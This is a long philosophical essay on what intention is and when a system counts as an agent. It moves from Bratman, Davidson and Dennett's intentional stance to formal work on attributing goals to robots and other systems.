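In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman illustrates what an intention involves with his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He has decided to go, so he no longer weighs up whether to. Instead, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he compares the cost and convenience of a taxi and a bus. If he decides on a taxi at six, at six he will normally at least try to take one.

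He will also tend not to reopen the question unless his relevant beliefs or desires change. Even if they do change, it can be reasonable to carry on. Suppose he has decided to go to the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than he expected. He might prefer a concert if he stopped to think, but thinking takes time and could upset other plans. Bratman counts this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention.

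Someone can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that there isn't time for both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because plans can only coordinate what people do if they can all be carried out.

This requirement led Bratman to reject the natural view that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and that the machines will shut down if he is about to. Each target is hard to hit, so trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. He hits target 1 through skill, and therefore intentionally. If this means he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying just as hard. He would then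 have had two intentions he knew were incompatible, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that the man intended something, such as trying for each target, but did not intend to hit target 1.

Hugh McCann objects mainly that this adds too many states that resemble intention without being it. One could instead keep the natural view and allow exceptions to the demand for consistency. If Bratman is right, though, we can know that someone did something intentionally without knowing exactly what they intended.

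Whether a simple machine can have intentions depends on how much the word requires. A Roomba on its way to the dock changes course if someone moves the dock, so something is guiding its movement, as Frankfurt required. But it has no wider set of plans that the trip must fit, and it can't reason about other means of getting there, such as asking someone to open a closed door. The Roomba may therefore have an intention if guidance is enough, but not if intention requires planning of Bratman's kind.

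### Intended and foreseen effects

Suppose the man at the pump doesn't care about politics. He knows that the water will poison the household, but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." Anscombe thinks this is not the kind of answer that would make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) says that if he goes on pumping for pay once he knows about the poison, he poisons them intentionally but does not intend to. They disagree about the word "intentionally" but agree that poisoning the household is not his aim.

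People have motives for describing their aims favourably, so what the man says can't be the only evidence. We can also ask what he would do in other circumstances. If someone replaced the poisoned water with clean water, a man who was only doing his job would keep pumping, but a man who intended to poison the household would look for more poison. Before the swap, the two men's arms might move in exactly the same way. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases a mathematical definition of intention on a related test of whether the agent would still prefer the action if a different one were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

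Much of the interest in this distinction comes from ethics. The doctrine of double effect says that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) compares two pilots. One bombs a city so that the enemy government, fearing more slaughter, will surrender. The other bombs a military facility and foresees that some civilians will die. On the standard view, only the first pilot intends to harm civilians.

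McMahan notes that even this is open to question. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that the first pilot's plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the government surrenders. If they turned out to be alive after that, the plan would still have worked. Most people find it absurd to conclude that the pilot did not intend to kill them, but it is hard to explain why without a rule for when two effects are so close that intending one means intending the other. A test based on what someone would do in other circumstances does not supply that rule, because the pilot might be delighted to learn that everyone had survived.

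### Whether behaviour is enough

Logical behaviourism defines intention in terms of what people do or would do. The view is appealing because the best tests for intention concern the same things. Its definitions can include dispositions as well as actual movements, so someone who intends to write a review but has not begun does not refute it.

Defining intentions as dispositions to behave has a circularity problem, which Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm both raised in 1957. Suppose we define Anna's intention to catch the train as a disposition to walk to the station at half past five. She will do so only if she believes that the train is running, and if she believes that it is leaving from another station, she will go there instead. So the definition has to mention her beliefs. But if we define the belief that the train is running by what she is disposed to do, we have to mention what she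 wants or intends, because someone with the same belief who wanted to avoid the journey would stay at home.

Defining the mental terms together avoids circularity, but it requires Anna to have several internal states that interact to produce what she does, so the definition is no longer purely behavioural.

Hilary Putnam attacked behaviourism by imagining a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. He then imagined people who also won't admit to being in pain. If such people are possible, pain cannot be a disposition to behave as people in pain usually do.

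The example is weaker against behavioural definitions of intention, because someone who would do nothing towards catching the train under any circumstances does not intend to catch it. The nearest equivalent is a prisoner who intends to escape but is determined to give no sign of it until the guard falls asleep. If the guard never sleeps, the prisoner never gives a sign. A behaviourist can say that the prisoner would escape if the guard slept, but that is true only if he would notice the guard sleeping and would still want to leave, so the definition again has to mention other mental states.

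In 1981 Ned Block described the opposite case, where the behaviour is present but the mind seems to be missing. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could give excellent answers to Anscombe's question "Why?", but the programmers would have done all the thinking behind them.

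Nobody could build this machine. If a person had only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries for the last turn alone, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument requires only that the machine is conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The impossibility does help explain why behaviour is such good evidence in practice. Anything that really holds long, sensible conversations must be doing something more economical than looking them up. (Daniel Dennett's test, in contrast, is whether treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour.)

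A functional definition gives a reason for excluding the table without mentioning neurons. Suppose the machine prints "I'm taking a taxi at six." Its later remarks will fit that plan because the programmers made them fit. Even if we group the entries that follow the remark and call them an intention, they don't combine with separate beliefs to produce new replies, as Bratman's plan combined with his beliefs about limousines. Changing one entry changes one reply, whereas changing one of a person's plans would change what they say and do in a great many situations.

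Because of examples like these, many philosophers came to prefer functional definitions, which constrain how a system is organized inside but not what it is made of. It is still hard to decide how much organization to require. A definition that requires every detail of human psychology excludes creatures that plan differently, while one that requires very little may include the Roomba.

### Mental events without strict laws

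Davidson thought that intentions and other attitudes had physical causes and effects, but that no strict law could connect them with physical states. His position, anomalous monism, rests on three premises:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental events. Seeing the clock makes Anna decide to leave, and her decision makes her legs move.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal".
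3. No strict laws exist by which anyone could predict or explain mental events described in mental terms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, the first two premises imply that a strict law covers Anna's decision and the movement of her legs, but the third seems to imply that there is no such law.

Davidson's solution is that one event causes another however we describe them, but laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. Some strict law covers Anna's decision, but it can't contain the word "decision". The event must therefore have another description in a vocabulary that does have strict laws, and Davidson thought only physics had such a vocabulary. So her decision is a physical event. This is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because mental descriptions do not appear in strict laws. It does not follow that everyone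 who decides to catch a train is in the same type of physical state.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Davidson based on rationality. When we say what someone intends, we try to make sense of it alongside everything else they think and do. If Anna says she intends to catch the train but sits down in a café shortly before it leaves, we look for an explanation. She may have misread the clock, changed her mind, or not meant what she said. We choose between these partly by asking which would make her most reasonable. We don't explain a neuron's firing by asking whether it is reasonable given what other neurons are doing.

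If a strict law stated that anyone in brain state N intends to catch a train, we might still find someone in N whose other attitudes and actions made no sense if they had that intention. The law would require us to attribute the intention, while the standards of rationality would count against it. Davidson held that these standards are part of what it is to have beliefs and intentions, so a physical law cannot override them.

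The best-known objection to anomalous monism is that it leaves mental properties with no effects, because only an event's physical properties appear in the strict laws. Another objection is that the third premise does not follow from what Davidson says about rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his support for it as loose. If the person in N makes no sense as someone who intends to catch a train, we may have described N too narrowly. A physical description that covered the rest of her brain, her history and her surroundings would also cover whatever makes her behaviour reasonable or unreasonable. On Kim's formulation of supervenience, some such physical condition must guarantee that anyone who meets it has the intention.

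Davidson's defenders can reply that this hardly counts as a law, because it would mention the exact state of a whole person and her surroundings. That state will probably never recur, so nobody could use the law to predict anything. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the third premise. Rationality may prevent anyone from finding a strict law that links intention to a manageable pattern of neural activity, while Anna's complete physical circumstances still guarantee that she intends to catch the train.

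## Treating a system as a rational agent

Davidson thought that we find out what Anna intends partly by assuming that she is reasonable. Daniel Dennett based a method of prediction on the same assumption. He applied it to animals and machines as well as people, and came to think that anything whose behavior it predicts well enough really has beliefs and desires.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

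In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explains the method with a chess-playing computer. Its opponent can try to predict its next move from any of three "stances". From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's exact state, tracing the energy through its circuits until the machine prints a reply. From the design stance, the opponent assumes every part works as designed and follows the program. From the intentional stance, the opponent works out the most rational move for a player with the computer's goals, such as checkmate, and its information about the board.

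Predicting a chess computer from the design stance takes less work than from the physical stance, but the predictions fail if a transistor burns out. The intentional stance takes even less work, but its predictions also fail if the program plays badly. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complicated for their designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent player. Someone repairing the machine would go back to the physical stance.

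The word "intentional" here comes from intentionality, which means being about something. Dennett capitalized the word in 1971 to avoid confusion with intentional action, but he includes intentions among the states we can ascribe to a system from this stance.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives rules for applying the intentional stance to people. We assume they believe the truths that are relevant to their interests and available from their experience. We also assume they have the desires they ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort. We then predict that they will act on these beliefs to get what they want. The predictions are often rough. We can't say exactly what a stock trader will buy today, but we may be confident that he won't buy utilities.

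These rules mention only beliefs and desires, which Bratman thinks are not enough for an intention, but we can add plans to the rules. Suppose Anna wants to catch the six o'clock train and also wants to stay for a drink. If we assume she has a settled plan to catch the train, we can predict that she won't reconsider every time a colleague mentions the pub. If this works better than predicting from her desires alone, then by Dennett's standard she has the plan.

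### Whether being predictable is enough

Dennett claims that "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On his view, to believe a particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

This may seem to make everything a believer. Dennett considers the lectern he is speaking from. Perhaps it believes that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, so it doesn't move. The prediction is correct, but we knew already that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Dennett therefore requires the stance to give us predictive power that we didn't have before. (Some such requirement is necessary, because there are proofs that one can always find some goal that fits a system's behaviour.)

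A thermostat is a less trivial case. We might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but there is little reason to say that its states are about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognize shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and makes it more reasonable to say that it has beliefs about this room. Dennett thinks there is no point in this process at which real belief begins.

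Ned Block's table of stored conversations is a harder case for Dennett. We could predict its replies very well by treating it as a sensible person, so by Dennett's test it would have beliefs. Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a table, so versatile behaviour is good evidence of a suitable internal organization. But if the table would have no beliefs even if it existed, then having beliefs must involve more than being predictable in this way.

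### The Martians on Wall Street

If having beliefs depends on what is useful to a predictor, it may depend on how clever the predictor is. Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians as far above us in intelligence as engineers are above thermostats. The Martians understand Wall Street as an enormous collection of particles. They can predict how every body on the street will move and calculate, days in advance, what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They don't need the idea of a buyer, a bid or a broker, or even the design stance. We seem to be believers only from the point of view of observers who can't make predictions this way.

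Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing an objective pattern. Suppose they watch a broker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. The market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used different words, or if another broker had placed the order. Dennett says that Martians who don't see this have missed something real, like someone who doesn't realize that a variety of devices could serve as an engine's spark plugs.

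He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. From her side of the conversation, they hear that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including the braking that prevents a crash at a junction five miles away. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

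Dennett points out that a Martian who bets with a human is treating the human as having beliefs. He thinks beings that predict and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves, so the Martians must have concepts like belief even if they don't apply them to us. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Nozick, because the Martians could have the concept of belief and still regard it as a convenience for slower minds.

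The General Motors example is a better reply. The Martians can calculate what would have happened if the broker had used his other hand or asked for 5,000 shares, but they have never sorted these possibilities by whether they amount to the same order. Like the scientist who knew everything about Anna except what an intention is, they lack a classification, and which cases belong together doesn't depend on what they think, because an order for 5,000 shares would affect the market differently whatever the Martians thought of it.

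### Patterns as shorter descriptions

Dennett's reply requires a sense in which a pattern is objectively present. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) takes this sense from information theory. It shows six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates runs of ten black dots with runs of ten white dots, so each frame contains five black bars, but a computer has added different amounts of noise. The bars are almost perfect in one frame and invisible in another.

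Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defines a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the full listing. Dennett accordingly says that data contain a real pattern if a more efficient description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

If only nine dots are wrong, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions. It takes ten bits to identify one of 900 dots, so the list takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to record every dot. We could instead number all the ways of choosing 225 dots out of 900 and send the number of the right one. There are about 2⁷²⁵ ways, so this takes about 725 bits, and even with a short description of the bars the total is less than 900. The pattern was there even though we couldn't use it to save bits with the first code we tried.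 If half the dots are wrong, knowing about the bars saves nothing.

Often we don't need an exact copy. For many purposes, "five bars with 25% noise" is enough, and it is much shorter.

Dennett applies this to the Game of Life. Since Life patterns can form a universal computer, one of them could play chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would cover about 10¹³ cells. Predicting a move from the birth-death rule alone would require tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realized that the pattern was playing chess could work out a likely move in their head, though they would be wrong if the program played badly or stray debris hit the machine.

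However, the birth-death rule and the starting arrangement already completely describe every later step. In a deterministic universe, the Martians' description would be just as complete, and far shorter than a list of where every particle is at every moment. So the Martians have found a pattern too, by Dennett's definition. But they lack a quick way to get an approximate answer about the features that interest us, such as the next chess move or the car in Mrs Gardner's drive. The intentional stance is mainly useful for reducing the computation needed for such answers, rather than for shortening an exact record.

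### Whether a pattern is real if nobody needs it

By the definition in *Real Patterns*, a pattern doesn't have to be useful to anyone or even noticeable. Dennett points out that a computer's "random" numbers come from a short subroutine. A long enough printout of them therefore has a short description, though it looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the subroutine. But he also says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, which ties it loosely to observers. These claims are compatible if the observer only has to be possible. Beings with different senses or interests might readily see patterns that we can't.

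If patterns don't need observers, though, there are a great many of them, and most are worthless. McAllister observes that empirical data exhibit many patterns. Dennett's comic example of a useless abstract object is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. It is defined as exactly as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Dennett leaves open whether such objects exist. He thinks the more interesting question is which of them deserve to be taken seriously, and he judges this by what they help us represent and predict.

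The pattern in the broker's behaviour would be there even if nobody needed it, though it would then deserve no more attention than the centre of the lost socks. People's interests explain why they look for beliefs and desires, but not why predictions based on those beliefs and desires come true. Dennett remarks that people have become rich by selling the patterns that astrologers see, but never by betting on them.

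A more serious threat to objectivity is that two patterns may fit one person equally well. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently and both predict her behaviour well over many years. Brown's interpretation implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she kills herself, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether Ella will order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there might be no further fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts differently. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

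This is plausible for Ella's general outlook but harder to accept for what she intended at the end. Dennett grants that the evidence in the last seconds would strongly favour Brown, but says that one would have to leave the intentional stance to use the details that made her act predictable. There might also be ordinary evidence of her intention, such as a letter from Ella explaining what she was about to do. Jones's interpretation could still be as good as Brown's overall, but Jones would have been wrong about that intention.

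### Nickel spheres that seem to hunt

Physicists studying nickel spheres have been in a position similar to that of Nozick's imaginary Martians. Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson of Argonne National Laboratory floated microscopic nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field at right angles to the surface. The spheres rotated and stirred the water around them. They lined up in chains, the chains formed segments, and the segments formed long structures that the researchers called snakes. Each snake pumped water out at both ends. At certain field frequencies, one end pumped harder than the other, and the snake began to swim.

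A plastic bead had the same effect. It drifted until it attached to one end of a snake, where it blocked the flow and formed a head. The snake then swam erratically, picking up loose spheres and going faster as it grew. Aranson joked that it had a very bad temper. A model from 2010 explains these "magnetic surface swimmers" using Newton's laws, electromagnetism and the Navier-Stokes equation for the flow of fluids.

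*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) examines this case. Beim Graben first concludes that understanding a system's physics doesn't stop people from taking the intentional stance towards it, since even the physicists found it natural to say that the snakes were hunting. This is correct, but it shows only that people find the stance tempting.

His second conclusion concerns how levels of description are related. He distinguishes four possibilities, according to whether the lower level provides necessary conditions for the higher-level description, sufficient conditions, both or neither:

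| | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | strong reduction | contextual emergence |
| **Not necessary** | supervenience | radical emergence |

He thinks the snakes are a case of contextual emergence. Their physics is necessary but not sufficient for the higher-level description, and the remaining conditions come from a context that keeps the higher-level pattern stable.

His model is temperature. The mechanics of molecules allows a huge range of statistical states, most of which have no temperature. Physicists pick out the states that have one by using the idea of thermal equilibrium, which does not come from mechanics. If two bodies are each in equilibrium with a third, they are in equilibrium with each other. Equilibrium therefore sorts bodies into classes, much as grouping the Roomba's infrared codes did. Equilibrium states are also stable, in that they don't change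 over time and small disturbances don't destroy them. For the snakes, the context includes the experimental set-up, such as water that is shallow enough. The snake is also stable in the further sense that swapping one nickel sphere for another makes no difference to it.

Whether this contradicts the claim that the parts and their surroundings fix the higher-level facts depends on what we include in the lower level. The laws of physics and a supply of nickel, water and magnetism don't guarantee that a snake will form. They do if we add the depth of the water, the frequency of the magnetic field and the position of every sphere, which are all physical facts. Contextual emergence also involves an observer, who decides which details to ignore. That decision determines which description we use, but it doesn't affect whether the description is true of what is in the beaker.

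The same reasoning leads beim Graben to reject the Martian example. In his view, nobody could predict a complex system by Laplacean methods, and even super-physicists would have to develop statistical physics and hydrodynamics. He may be right about any physics that someone could practise. But Nozick only needs the Martians to be conceivable, and Martians who used hydrodynamics could still make their predictions without the idea of a buyer.

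Beim Graben uses a restated second law of thermodynamics to explain why the snakes seem rational. Under this law, a system driven away from equilibrium takes the most efficient available path for dissipating energy. A snake dissipates more by swimming and growing than by staying still, so in this thin sense it "prefers" to hunt. A layer of liquid heated from below "prefers" to circulate in the same sense, so this kind of preference is not enough for an intention. A hunting animal would go round a barrier to reach its prey, and beim Graben describes no test of whether the snakes would.

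He agrees that the snakes don't really have beliefs. He thinks true believers are systems that can take the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. Dennett does not require this. It seems too strict, since Anscombe's cat can stalk a bird without any view about the bird's beliefs or its own.

### Fiction, definition or evidence

Suppose we predict a system's behavior well by treating it as a rational agent. That success has at least three interpretations, and Dennett's writings have encouraged two of them.

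In 1971 Dennett wrote that we may have to treat a chess computer "as if" it had beliefs and desires, and that calling it an intentional system did not imply that it really had them. This suggests that beliefs and intentions are useful fictions, which is how the philosopher Peter Smith regards centres of gravity. The Earth and the Moon do not, strictly, attract each other as two single points, but calculations that assume they do are often accurate enough. Smith also saw why comparing beliefs to centres of gravity does not suit Dennett's view of beliefs. An exact account of the forces shows that the two-point description is false, but an exact account of the particles on Wall Street does not show that a broker's order for 500 shares never happened.

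On the second account, a system is an agent because the stance works well on it. Dennett took this view in 1981, and again in 2009, when he wrote that anything usefully and voluminously predictable from the stance is "by definition" an intentional system. Once we know how well the stance works on a system, no further question remains about whether it is an agent. This account does not make agency a matter of opinion, since how well the stance works is an objective fact, but it has to count Block's table as an agent.

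The third account comes from *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025). List thinks that success with the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent but does not make it one. He compares inferring agency from this success to the way physicists conclude that gravity exists because assuming it explains so much.

List defines an agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, so a known mechanism without such states is evidence against agency. On this account, the snakes are unconvincing as agents because rotating magnets and flowing water explain the behaviour that talk of hunger predicts, and nothing in that mechanism looks like a representation of prey or a goal. A believer in the second account could reasonably reply that the stance predicts too little about the snakes, but this reply would not work for the table,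 about which the stance would predict a great deal.

In List's view, the evidence is strongest when the intentional stance is necessary for explaining what a system does. If it is necessary only because human beings can't do the Martians' calculations, that is weak evidence about the system. But those calculations, taken one at a time, would not explain why so many different movements have the same effect on the market. To explain that, the Martians would have to say what the movements have in common, and the natural answer is that each places the same order. List's account is the most convincing of the three if he means this kind of necessity.

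### Heil's objection

List's inference from levels of description to levels of reality has the same form. John Heil rejects it, and thinks such inferences depend on a mistake he calls the Picture Theory. Rosenkrantz, reviewing Heil's 2003 book *From an Ontological Point of View*, describes the theory as the idea that we can infer the character of reality from how we represent it, so that every meaningful predicate has a matching property. Heil thinks many philosophers rely on the Picture Theory, though few would endorse it openly.

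Heil does not object to levels of description or explanation. He accepts that human beings, fish and extraterrestrials could all be in pain, but denies that they would share a higher-level property. Each would have its own physical quality, and these qualities would resemble one another imperfectly. Similarly, a wine glass and a clay vase are both fragile without sharing a single property of fragility. Heil treats mental states as real, since he identifies each mental quality with a neurological one. On his view, Anna and the man asleep on the bench both intend to catch the train because they are in somewhat similar states.

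Eklund (2009) argues in *On Some Recent Criticisms of the ‘Linguistic’ Approach to Ontology* that Heil has not identified a position that anyone holds. List, at least, relies only on descriptions that successful sciences can't do without, and doesn't assume that every predicate names a property.

But Heil can also explain why those descriptions succeed. He identifies a thing's qualities with its powers, so states that resemble one another will tend to have similar effects. A single word for these states will then support good predictions, even if it names no additional property. Rosenkrantz objects that Heil seems to need indefinitely many basic relations of resemblance. Another question is how Anna's state resembles the sleeping man's, since their neurons are doing very different things. The clearest similarity is in what the two states will lead them to do, such as getting to the station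 by six. List and Heil will agree about which people intend to catch the train, though List can call that shared role a higher-level property and Heil can call it a resemblance between two physical properties.

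## Whether every system can be described as having goals

It is very easy to find a goal for a system. Anna and the man asleep on the bench will both get to the station by six, so it is natural to say that they have the same goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C behaves as if its goal were to set the room to 20°C. A rock rolling downhill can be described as wanting to roll downhill, or equally as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. If we can find a goal for anything, we learn nothing about a system by saying that it has one.

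### A goal for any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make this worry precise. They describe a system only by its behaviour. At each step it receives a sensor value from a finite set S and produces an action from a finite set A. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action after any history of sensor values and actions. They assume an observer, the "theorist", knows the whole policy, including how the system would respond to inputs it never receives.

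The theorist then imagines an environment, ε, that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor values. At every step it also produces a signal that the system cannot observe, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. The policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a better chance of at least one success:

Pr(at least one ⊤ | π, ε) ≥ Pr(at least one ⊤ | π′, ε) for every policy π′.

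If this holds, the theorist may describe the system as believing that it is in ε and trying to succeed there. The imagined environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

Every policy is optimal for some environment. For example, if an environment signals success at the first step whatever the system does, all policies do equally well in it, so all are optimal. A policy is usually optimal for many other environments too, and these can be very different from one another.

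If every policy is optimal in an environment, knowing that a system acts optimally there doesn't help predict what it will do. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies can be the only optimal policy in some environment, and prove that these are exactly the deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random.

Every deterministic policy qualifies because we can build an environment in which always following that policy is the only way to be certain of eventual success. The environment picks sensor values at random and, at each step, signals success with probability 1/2 if every action so far has matched the policy. After one wrong action, it never signals success.

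A random policy can't be the only optimal one. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, and this is optimal. Its chance of success is the average of the chances from going left and from going right. If one of these were higher than the other, always going that way would be better than tossing the coin, so they must be equal, and always going left is also optimal.

This changes if memory is limited. Suppose a driver needs the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, or never does, she won't get there. If she turns off with probability 1/2 each time, she succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), uses a version of this puzzle to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among systems without memory.

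The framework also shows why beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose a system's first action succeeds nine times out of ten, leading to situation X, and otherwise fails, leading to situation Y. The system can't tell which situation it is in. To succeed with its next action, it must choose action A in X or action B in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. A theorist who saw it choose B could say either that it was sure it was in Y, or that it thought X much more likely but had no use for a second success.

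McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" because one might have hoped that agents would behave in some distinctive way. But the theorem shows only that a suitable environment exists. "The Roomba is trying to reach its dock in this living room" specifies the environment and the goal in advance, and most policies are not optimal for that combination. A goal description becomes uninformative if we choose the environment after seeing the behaviour, as Dennett did with his lectern.

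The environment in the proof is also useless for prediction, because it contains a complete copy of the policy and nobody could construct it without already knowing what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues agree that attributing such beliefs would rarely be worthwhile, and say that their framework does not yet include a way to tell better attributions from worse ones.

### A robot on a grid

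Descriptions can be ranked by length, following Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description. For example, a robot might move on an 8 by 8 grid with its charger in one cell. In each of the other 63 cells, the robot has one fixed move (up, down, left or right). Recording one of four moves takes two bits, so a table of the robot's moves takes 126 bits.

Naming the charger's cell takes only six bits, since there are 2⁶ cells. But to work out the moves from the charger's position, we also need a planning rule, such as "take a shortest route, going sideways first if there is a choice". The goal description is shorter only if this rule takes fewer than 120 bits.

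For a single robot, the description with a goal probably isn't shorter than the table, because the rule would have to fit in 120 bits, which is only fifteen characters of ordinary computer text. However, the same rule works wherever the charger is. If the rule takes 4,000 bits, describing 34 robots with chargers in different places takes 34 × 126 = 4,284 bits with tables, and 4,000 + 34 × 6 = 4,204 bits with goals. People use the idea of a goal to understand far more than 34 things, so the length of the rule soon stops mattering.

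Now suppose someone builds a wall (#) between the robot (R) and the charger (C):

```
    1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
1   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . # . . .
3   . . . . # . . .
4   R . . . # . . C
5   . . . . # . . .
6   . . . . # . . .
7   . . . . # . . .
8   . . . . . . . .
```

According to the old table, the robot moves right in every cell of row 4, so it should get stuck against the wall after three moves. According to the goal description, it should go three cells right, three up, four right and three down, reaching the charger in 13 moves. The wall makes only six entries in the table wrong, those for the cells immediately to its left, but a robot that followed the table would get stuck from any of 24 starting cells.

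Which prediction comes true depends on the robot. If it looks up its moves in a stored table, it will get stuck and the goal description will be wrong, but if it plans, the table will be wrong. A third kind of robot might head sideways towards the charger and, when something blocks it, turn right and follow the obstacle until it can continue. It would go round the bottom of the wall and reach the charger in 15 moves.

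Without the wall, the three robots behave identically, and calling them goal-directed is equally accurate for each. The wall distinguishes them, just as replacing the poisoned water with clean water would distinguish the two men at the pump.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared descriptions of a system mathematically. They simulated a system moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated whether its path was more probable if it was an agent or a device.

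A device in their experiment reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, knows the layout and usually takes one of the best available moves. Both kinds of system can make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

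P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

Each probability on the right is an average over all the agents or all the devices. Their figures imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
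| Moving at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a device that reacts only to what is in front of it would be unlikely to get there.

This method avoids the no-go theorem because it doesn't require agents to do anything that a device could not. It compares how probable each explanation makes the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. For example, one path led towards the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. If an agent could have only one goal, the device explanation was better by about a trillion to one. If agents could change goals, the agent explanation was better by about 700 trillion to one for the same path.

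Another of their systems turned whenever it met a wall, and the method classified it as a device. Their list of goals included only the four balloons, although one might say that this system wanted to avoid walls. The researchers think the impression of agency fades once we have a simple mechanical rule for the behaviour.

In a more general version of the method, the observer considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding a program that does the agent's planning, like the grid robot's planning rule, and this lengthens the description by no more than the length of that program. If the observer also penalizes programs that take a long time to run, device descriptions are penalized for computation that agent descriptions are not, and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues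 suggest correcting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals, but the observer chooses how heavy to make it.

### Checking the internal states

The grid robots differ on the inside, so it would help to look there. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) consider a machine whose internal state m determines its output ω(m) and changes when it receives an input. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to choose actions without seeing the exact state of the world. To interpret the machine as solving a POMDP, we imagine a world with hidden states and rewards. We also need a map ψ that assigns each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states.

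The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When an input takes the machine from m to m′, Bayes' rule takes the belief ψ(m) to the belief ψ(m′).
- The machine's output is always the best action for its current belief. In symbols, ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the policy that earns the most reward on average.

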